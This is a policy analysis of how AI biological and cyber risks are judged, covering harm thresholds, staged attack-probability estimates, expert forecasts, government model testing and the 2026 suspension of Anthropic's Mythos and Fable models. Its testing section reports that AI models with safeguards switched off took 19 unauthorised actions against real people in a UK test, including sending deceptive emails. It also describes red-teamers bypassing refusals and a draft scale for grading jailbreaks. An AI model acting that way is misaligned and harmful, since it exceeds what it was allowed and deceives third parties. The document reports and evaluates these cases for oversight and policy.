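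AI companies set a much higher threshold when they chose it themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same dollar figure but described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals". Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Anthropic has revised that policy several times since. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

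OpenAI also has a lower threshold for legal purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The risks it covers include a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. Anthropic must also apply California's definition, because its revenue is far above the $500 million at which the law's main duties begin.

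The next table applies these lines to the five events as if an AI model had contributed materially to each, although none had.

| Event | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | OpenAI's legal framework (2026) | OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) and Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack | Probably, on serious injuries | Not on deaths alone | No |
| Anthrax letters | Not on casualties; possibly on cost | Possibly on cost | No |
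| Goiânia accident | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| NotPetya | On cost, but only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Yes, on cost | No |
| Pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these answers depend on wording. The Tokyo attack is above California's threshold only because the law counts serious injuries, and with roughly 50 severe cases it is close to the line. The earlier draft's threshold of 100 would probably have excluded it. The answer for the anthrax letters depends on whether decontaminating a building counts as repairing property damage. Much of NotPetya's cost came from interrupted business, and a court might not treat all of that as property damage either, but the total is so far above $1 billion that this may not matter.

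Only the pandemic in the table meets the companies' higher threshold. NotPetya, often described as the costliest cyberattack in history, would have had to cost at least twenty times as much to reach it. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with smaller harms.

OpenAI's threshold also exceeds California's by more for cyberattacks than for weapons. California treats 50 people killed or badly hurt as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million a person. OpenAI pairs thousands of people with hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million a person. To meet OpenAI's threshold rather than California's, a weapon has to harm perhaps forty times as many people, while a cyberattack has to do about two hundred times as much financial damage. OpenAI may not have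 intended this difference, since both of its figures are round. It still tracks cyber capabilities, partly because it thinks they could lead to attacks on military and industrial systems.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards once a model can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It associates that level of capability with more frequent terrorist attacks. Most such attacks in the past killed far fewer than the thousands of people in the framework's definition of severe harm. So the definition helps OpenAI choose which subjects to watch, but OpenAI acts on lesser dangers within them.

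### Ranking by the worst case

If probabilities are so uncertain, one option is to rank the threats by the worst harm each could cause. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University recommends something close to this within biology. It wants CAISI to start from outcomes, with pandemics at the top, then work out which AI capabilities could lead to them before designing tests. It argues that no one can test a model for every biological harm it might cause, and that running dozens of expensive tests would be hard to sustain and would draw attention to lesser dangers. OpenAI applies the same reasoning across categories when it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because the potential severity is higher.

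One reason to favour this approach is that the pandemic in the table of past events killed hundreds of thousands of times as many people as the other four events together. A policy that prevented those four but made a pandemic very slightly more likely would have done more harm than good. Another reason is that governments and companies can learn from smaller attacks, whereas an engineered pandemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Governments changed how they handle mail after the anthrax letters, and companies changed how they keep backups after NotPetya.

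The main objection is that the ranking then depends on very small probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose somebody claims that one misuse of AI has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth. That is eight expected deaths a year, four times what AI added through attack A in the earlier example. If the chance is one in a trillion, the figure is less than 0.01. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart by experiment, so the ranking would depend on who could imagine the most frightening threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a later dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed thief persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that Pascal is very unlikely to receive.

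The historical record does little to settle such disputes. No known attack has caused a pandemic in the eighty years since the Second World War, but if the chance had been 3.7% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record is therefore some evidence against a higher risk, but it fits an annual risk of 1% almost as well as one in a million.

The worst case also depends partly on what the assessor imagines. If the reference for a chemical attack were Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, rather than Tokyo, chemical weapons would also pass the companies' threshold. A cyberattack that started a nuclear war would pass any threshold. If assessors can imagine a terrible enough outcome for every category, ranking by the worst case no longer separates them.

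One way to rule out far-fetched threats is to set conditions that a threat must meet. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five. There must be a plausible path from the AI to severe harm, the harm must be severe enough, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must also be one that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The first condition excludes very unlikely scenarios unless somebody can explain how they would happen. But because of the measurement condition, a threat can rank lower just because it is hard to test, no matter how many people it could kill. OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological threats out of its closely tracked group, and notes elsewhere that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified work.

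Another remedy is to work out how wrong the probability estimate would have to be to change the ranking. In the invented example, A would overtake B only if B's true chance were more than 250 times lower than estimated. An official can therefore put B first without knowing the true figure, as long as no serious expert thinks the estimate is that far off. This doesn't work if experts disagree by a factor of ten thousand, as they easily could about an engineered pandemic.

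The argument for judging threats by their worst case is convincing for biology, because past pandemics show how large the loss can be and how it spreads, and only the probability is in doubt. It is a better guide to what to test first than to what to restrict. A test that could show whether AI adds 5 deaths a year or 50,000 is worth a lot of money, and a test on an attack that could kill only a few people could never reveal anything so important. Restricting a model is certain to burden its honest users, while the benefit depends on whether AI raises the chance of an attack or the number of people it would kill. If AI does neither, it adds nothing to the expected harm, even if the attack would kill a million people.

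## How the imminence of each threat is judged

Imminence is how soon AI help could turn an intention into a successful attack, and how likely that is. The expected-harm formula already includes the chance of success, and imminence adds the timing. For cybercrime, analysts can start from many real cases. Terrorists have carried out very few biological attacks and no nuclear ones, so for these threats analysts divide an attack into stages, estimate each stage separately and combine the results.

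### From intention to attack in five stages

The analyst first names an actor, because a model that teaches a state laboratory nothing could be very useful to three people in a rented garage. The next step is to divide the attack into broad stages:

- intent, where the group decides to go ahead;
- planning, where it works out what to do;
- acquisition, where it gets the materials, tools or money;
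- production or access, where it makes the weapon or gets into the computer network;
- delivery, where it reaches the victims or does the damage.

The percentage for each stage is the share of attempts that get past it, out of those that reach it. Multiplying the percentages gives the chance that an attempt succeeds from start to finish. The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Intent | Planning | Acquisition | Production or access | Delivery | Overall |
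|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal stages | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| AI eases planning and production | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10.1% |
| One hard stage | 90% | 90% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| AI eases planning, which was already easy | 90% | 99% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.1% |
| AI makes everything except acquisition certain | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| AI eases the hard stage | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10.1% |

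If an attempt must pass five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance to 90% at two stages and leaves the other three unchanged, about 10% succeed, or 3.2 times as many.

The five stages are seldom equally hard for a real attacker. In the third row, 19 out of 20 attempts fail at acquisition. An AI model that wrote nearly perfect plans for this group might do very well in a test, but it would raise the overall chance of success only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Even if AI made every other stage certain to succeed, the overall chance could not exceed 5%. Raising the chance of success at acquisition to 50% would increase the overall chance tenfold. The analyst therefore looks for the stage where most attempts by that actor would fail, and asks whether AI makes it easier. For a nuclear weapon, that stage is probably getting the uranium or plutonium,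 which a language model can't supply.

The same arithmetic helps defenders. If two independent safeguards each stop half the attempts that reach them, only a quarter get past both. Steph Guerra, who built up the US government's capacity to test models at NIST, said in a podcast by the research institute RAND (2026) that attackers could get around any single safeguard. She recommends nine safeguards to make the whole path to a biological attack harder.

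The table also covers only one attempt per attacker. A group with a 3.1% chance of success per attempt would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Cyberattacks are easy to repeat, so they can be a more imminent threat even when single attempts usually fail.

A hacker may use a new model within hours of its release, but a group that has to learn laboratory work for a biological attack may need a year or more. So if no biological attack follows in the months after a release, that is only weak evidence that the model was harmless.

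### A worked estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this kind of method to individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He used past cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with rare events in other fields. His model estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

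Righetti then supposed that AI had become good at laboratory coaching and attack planning. Specifically, he supposed that an experiment had found that AI's help enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and that a panel of experts had judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. In his model, the number of people who could carry out the technical work and avoid being stopped rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

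So capability rises elevenfold but risk only about sevenfold, mainly because the people who gain the capability through AI are less likely to attempt an attack. Righetti assumed that about one in three million capable biologists with laboratory doctorates would attempt one each year, against one in 33 million of the other graduates. He doubled the graduates' rate in the AI scenario. Guerra says AI could also lower motivational barriers. Someone who would never have considered an attack feasible may start to do so after learning from a model how to begin.

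The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI's help and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without AI is higher than Righetti's central estimate with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

How often people attempt attacks is especially hard to estimate, and no test of a model can measure it. If would-be attackers were ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both his estimates would be about ten times too high, but AI would still multiply the risk by seven. Officials can therefore learn more from tests about how much AI multiplies the risk than about how large the risk is.

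### What tests and trends can show

Capability tests give evidence about the stages of an attack where a model might help, such as planning or laboratory work. A test can show that a model answers questions about these stages as well as an expert does. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a paper from December 2024, warned against reading such a result as a measure of the whole attack. It concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with having the internet. It also found no detailed account of how better access to information raises the risk across all the stages.

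The conclusion about models is now dated, because AI has improved greatly since 2024, but the objection about stages is still a good one. Tests can also understate the danger, because testers have limited time and an attacker who keeps trying for months may get more out of a model than they did.

Analysts estimate when models will reach a dangerous level of ability mainly by extrapolating from how fast they have improved. Small differences in the assumed rate soon make a large difference to the forecast. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold. The dangerous level is also a guess, and it may be hard to tell when a model has reached it. A forum post, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, gave late 2025 as the median date by which models could help novices acquire and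 use biological weapons. That date has passed without a known attack, but that doesn't show whether the models had the ability.

The National Cyber Security Centre has made a more useful prediction about cyberattacks, which people will be able to check because it gives a date, a kind of target and a method. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across Britain's critical infrastructure. Attackers already exploit such flaws, so the centre has to predict only that AI will let them do more of it, whereas there is no similar record from which to predict the first AI-assisted epidemic.

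### What MI5 reported in October 2026

Intelligence agencies can investigate whether anyone wants to carry out an attack. Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. MI5 had also caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

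LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes McCallum as calling AI's potential to change the threat from existing or new bioweapons "not yet realised", but also "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". Answering questions afterwards, he said that for 25 years many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had found them hard to get. He worried that AI could give relatively unsophisticated people dangerous knowledge if its safeguards failed. He described the possibility of AI generating new pathogens as a separate risk.

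In terms of the five stages, McCallum was saying that intent has existed for decades and later stages have stopped most attempts. His statement is good evidence that MI5 considers the danger serious. It is also fairly good evidence that MI5 had no confirmed case of AI making a biological attack possible, because the head of a security service has little reason to play down a threat. But he gave no probability or date, and outsiders can't examine the intelligence behind his judgement. His ranking also appears to combine imminence with severity, since he gave the greatest weight to something that hasn't happened.

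Britain publishes a rating of how likely a terrorist attack is. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists five levels, from "low" to "critical", and gives the current level as "severe", meaning that an attack is highly likely. Only the definition of "critical" mentions timing. It means that an attack is highly likely "in the near future". The rating covers all forms of terrorism, so a rise may have nothing to do with AI or biological weapons.

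Intelligence agencies can overestimate a threat by mistaking a boast for a plan, or underestimate it by missing a person who works alone and tells nobody. AI companies see some of what such people ask, but have trouble telling why they ask it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of people using Claude for biological work that could have weapons applications. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes that the company did not claim these users meant harm.

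MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to bring such evidence together. McCallum said its assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. The centre draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report based on Politico's coverage, adds that the centre is partly meant to stop departments issuing conflicting assessments. The government, not the centre, will decide how to respond. McCallum also said MI5's specialists, who study what Britain's opponents might do over the next five years, were seeing AI shorten those timescales.

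### What experts have forecast, and how well

When tests, trends and intelligence leave a gap, researchers can ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) as the largest survey of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. The study asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various safeguards and advances in AI would change that chance.

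| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The last row shows a scenario in which companies keep their most advanced models private and make their safeguards harder to bypass, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk.

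Most participants expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. There are good reasons not to conclude from this result that the experts' estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%.

One problem is that the experts' estimates are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza virus than for one where a model does well on a written test, though the first sounds much more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that AI would be advanced in many other ways by 2028. They may also have assumed that a model with such a score would be more useful in a laboratory than it turned out to be.

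A second survey supports this explanation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a laboratory experiment with novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI access to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without. The superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they also expected AI to help.

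Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Written test scores are a weak guide to practical help, so an official who infers practical danger from them could also overestimate that danger.

The second group's baseline for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, though these forecasts came after o3 had matched the virologists. The two groups had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, if forecasters had treated the test score as a fivefold increase in risk, the later baseline should have been higher. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result of the laboratory experiment, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

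The median forecasts in the two surveys were similar when forecasters assumed that novices had greater practical ability. The second group put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices in a future experiment could do the laboratory tasks, and the first group put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. Individual forecasts varied widely, however. In the second survey's first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasts also cover outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, so they don't measure the chance of an attack alone.

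Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2005 US senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Within two years someone had poisoned Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in London, and insurgents in Iraq had added chlorine to truck bombs. Neither was the mass-casualty attack that many people feared. Whether the experts were right depends on what counts as an attack, so a forecast like this is of little use unless the forecasters define the term beforehand.

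### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Developers have to decide on safeguards before this evidence is complete. Some now adopt stronger protections when they can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out long tasks on its own virtual computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it could help novices enough that OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It added protections such as training the model to refuse risky requests and automatically monitoring conversations. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

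The best argument for this rule is that definitive proof of the capability might come only with an attack, whereas a company that acts too early can loosen its safeguards later. By Righetti's estimates, even a small chance of the capability would justify a great deal of inconvenience from safeguards that removed most of the danger. In his scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. A 1% chance that a model creates this danger would therefore be equivalent to 120 expected deaths, or $1 billion, a year.

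The argument against the rule is that it can treat a lack of evidence as a finding. Suppose 30 novices try a difficult laboratory task with a model's help and all of them fail. Even if the model enabled one novice in 20 to succeed, a group of 30 would have no successes about one time in five. The testers therefore can't rule out that level of ability, and with fewer volunteers they could rule out even less. This means a model is more easily classed as possibly dangerous when the test is poor. A journalist or minister may then read "High capability" as a demonstrated ability, when the label partly reflects how little the testers could learn.

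The rule also gives companies a lot of discretion, because some doubt remains after every test. Without a stated limit on acceptable doubt, a company could apply the rule to one model and not another for commercial reasons. Honest users also bear some of the burden.

The rule is a sensible basis for safeguards that a company can later relax, provided the company explains which result would lead it to do so, but it is a poor basis for judging imminence. OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent showed that the company was uncertain and took the danger seriously, so officials would be wrong to treat it as evidence that an attack is closer.

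### Joining model tests to threat intelligence

Some of this uncertainty exists because different organisations hold the evidence for different stages. Developers and testers know what a model can do, and companies can see some of what their users ask. Intelligence agencies know more about who wants to carry out an attack and what has held them back. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office where organisations would pool both kinds of information.

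A developer may find that its new model is much better at planning attacks. This result is urgent if the groups an agency is watching have materials but are stuck on the planning, while the model changes little if they already have adequate plans but can't get materials. Neither the developer nor the agency can judge how urgent the result is without the other's information.

Hersman thinks this gap is more serious in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are common, the route from capability to misuse is fairly clear, and companies and governments already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Known cases of biological misuse are rare, much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and she finds no established channel for government and AI companies to share it.

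Even with cyber capabilities, the government and Anthropic had no agreed process for resolving their dispute in June 2026. On 12 June, the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards. Anthropic said the cause was a way around the safeguards that worked only in narrow cases. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides made up the rules as they went and had no shared set of facts. The episode also damaged the trust her proposal depends on.

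Others share Hersman's wish for more exchange. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a single federal point for collecting information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national security intelligence with developers. MI5's new centre already connects a government tester with intelligence officers, but a developer would still need a way to learn what they conclude.

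Pooling information would help most with groups an agency already watches. It would help much less with the lone attackers in Righetti's model, because an agency may never have heard of them.

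## How a category becomes a test, and what follows from the result

No law requires an American developer to give CAISI a model, so government testing starts with an agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before and after public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counts these five companies as all the major American developers of advanced models, though that leaves out Meta.

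### From the developer to the testers and back

Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give testers models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what an attacker would get by getting around the model's refusals.

Specialists from other agencies join the work through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is necessary for serious nuclear questions. CAISI leads the unclassified testing, which can include much of the cyber and biological work. Since March 2026 it has worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

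The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to change. The public sees little of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has published some evaluations, including one in 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models and test them without an agreement.

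By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Testing has become routine, but the count does not show how many tests revealed a danger or led a developer to change a model. CAISI's position is also insecure, because it has no permanent legal standing and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would provide it. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites reporting that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

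### Four kinds of test

Testers usually start with the cheapest tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are worrying.

The cheapest test is a set of questions. A computer can put hundreds of them to a model and grade the answers within hours. The results are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. If a model does badly on basic virology, it is unlikely to guide someone well through laboratory work, so testers may be able to stop there. But a model with a high score may have seen the answers during training, and a beginner may not know what to ask it or how to carry out its advice.

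For a long task, testers give the model a computer, some software and a goal, such as finding the flaw in a practice program. They can then observe its work instead of inferring its ability from answers. But the result depends on the tools, the time and the number of attempts they allow. If a model succeeds in only one run out of ten, a single test will probably miss the ability. An attacker can often make ten attempts, so testers who stop after one may badly underestimate the danger.

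Long tasks can also do damage if the model has internet access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Turning off the safeguards was part of what made the models easier to measure, but it also removed restraints on their actions. The institute is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring.

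Trials with people are the only direct way to measure uplift, but they are slow and expensive. Suppose AI raises the share of beginners who complete a task from 5% to 15%. Testers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase by the usual statistical standard. A laboratory trial may last weeks, and the developer may have a better model by the time it ends. The volunteers also differ from attackers, who may work longer and care more about succeeding.

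In the remaining kind of test, the safeguards are on and specialists try to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. Getting that help proves that a way around the safeguards exists, but a failed attempt shows only that those specialists couldn't find one in the time they had.

Testers must also decide how much a successful bypass matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a scale for cyber bypasses. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that assessors give four scores from zero to three, for how much ability the bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added ability counts most. A bypass scores zero for added ability if it only gives an attacker something criminals already sell.

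This is a sensible way to separate serious failures from embarrassing ones, but the scores depend on what else is available. As other models improve, the same bypass can score lower even though it helps the attacker just as much. The forum advises against using the draft until it has considered comments, which are due by 21 December 2026.

### From the harmless task to the dangerous one

The most realistic test would often be illegal or too dangerous, so testers use harmless proxy tasks. To apply a proxy's result to the real danger, they list the skills the real task requires, check which of these the proxy also requires, and estimate the effect of the skills it leaves out.

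Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of volunteers with AI complete a harmless laboratory task, and 20% of those without it do. The dangerous task has one more step, and experts think one in five of the successful volunteers would complete it, whether or not they had AI. The estimated success rates on the dangerous task are then 10% with AI and 4% without.

The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to six, but AI still multiplies the chance of success by two and a half. Multipliers therefore carry over from proxies better than gaps do, if AI makes no difference to the extra step. If AI also helped with that step, the multiplier would be higher. The experts' "one in five" is also a judgement, and running the harmless experiment more carefully will not make it more accurate.

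When a proxy task is easier than the real one, failure is usually more informative than success, because people who can't do the easier task with AI's help are unlikely to manage the harder one. But a failure is informative only if the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's order of June 2026 added a separate testing process for cyber capabilities. According to the Federal Register text, its leaders are the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Trump gave them 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard way of measuring how good models are at cyber tasks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director,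 the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.

The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Under the order, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to these partners. News reports often describe this period as the month before a model's release, but the partners may receive the model well before the public does.

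The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or clearance for a new model, so under its terms a company could learn that its model was above the threshold and release it the same day.

The White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline, and its staff discussed the contents with companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who described it to reporters.

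| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | The August framework, as Nolan and Axios describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Version | Models under development | As close to ready for launch as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from more than one agency |
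| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | A high-security setting, detailed access records and limits on use by the company's own staff |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Names and conditions not public |

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The gap may matter less than it seems, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer and the government can download their models once they are released. But it can't prevent or reverse the release.

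The limit on the company's own staff could be the most important reported provision, if the report is accurate. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and a review that covers only the public release would miss any harm from that use.

In August the administration had not said which models the framework was likely to cover or when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how many models, if any, have been reviewed.

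### What a result can lead to

The mildest response to a test result is for the developer to fix the problem privately. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Keeping a flaw private until it is fixed makes sense, because publishing it earlier would help attackers.

Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with organisations that will use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The trusted partners in Trump's order would have this role. Developers can instead restrict a model, as Anthropic did with the first version of Mythos, or delay its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A government test may influence such decisions, but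 the company still makes them.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 resulted from a licence requirement. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreigners who worked for Anthropic. The company then cut off all users, apparently because it couldn't easily separate foreigners from Americans.

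The legal basis was export law, not Executive Order 14409. The Harvard Law Review identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Such a notice lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies.

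This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Its legal basis is uncertain because it isn't settled whether a company exports anything when a model on an American server answers a question from someone abroad. If a court decided that it doesn't, the department might lose much of this power.

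Anthropic said it had not received a detailed written case about the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The government therefore took its strongest known step against a model without the kind of joint assessment it had created TRAINS to provide.

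Commerce later allowed release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely, after 18 days. The case is good evidence that the US government can stop a model quickly. No published test result explains the suspension or its end, so the case is poor evidence that testing leads to a proportionate response. A shared scale for bypasses, such as the one the Frontier Model Forum has since drafted, would at least have given the two sides a common way to argue about how serious that weakness was.

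### Who should set and judge the thresholds

Much of the criticism of Trump's order concerns the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Under the order, the NSA shares the work on the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult other officials. But all of these officials belong to the same administration, and the director doesn't have to follow their advice.

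The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and wants to use the models it judges. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision. The best argument for giving the agency the job is that few other organizations know as much about attacking well-defended networks, and a less expert judge might miss a dangerous capability or see one where none exists.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that people can see and question its decisions. That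 agency would probably still have to borrow the NSA's experts.

Critics disagree about whether the process is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly or the review was too short. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the process a "de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms can be right about different companies. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears another letter like the one in June, may feel unable to refuse, while others can ignore the process.

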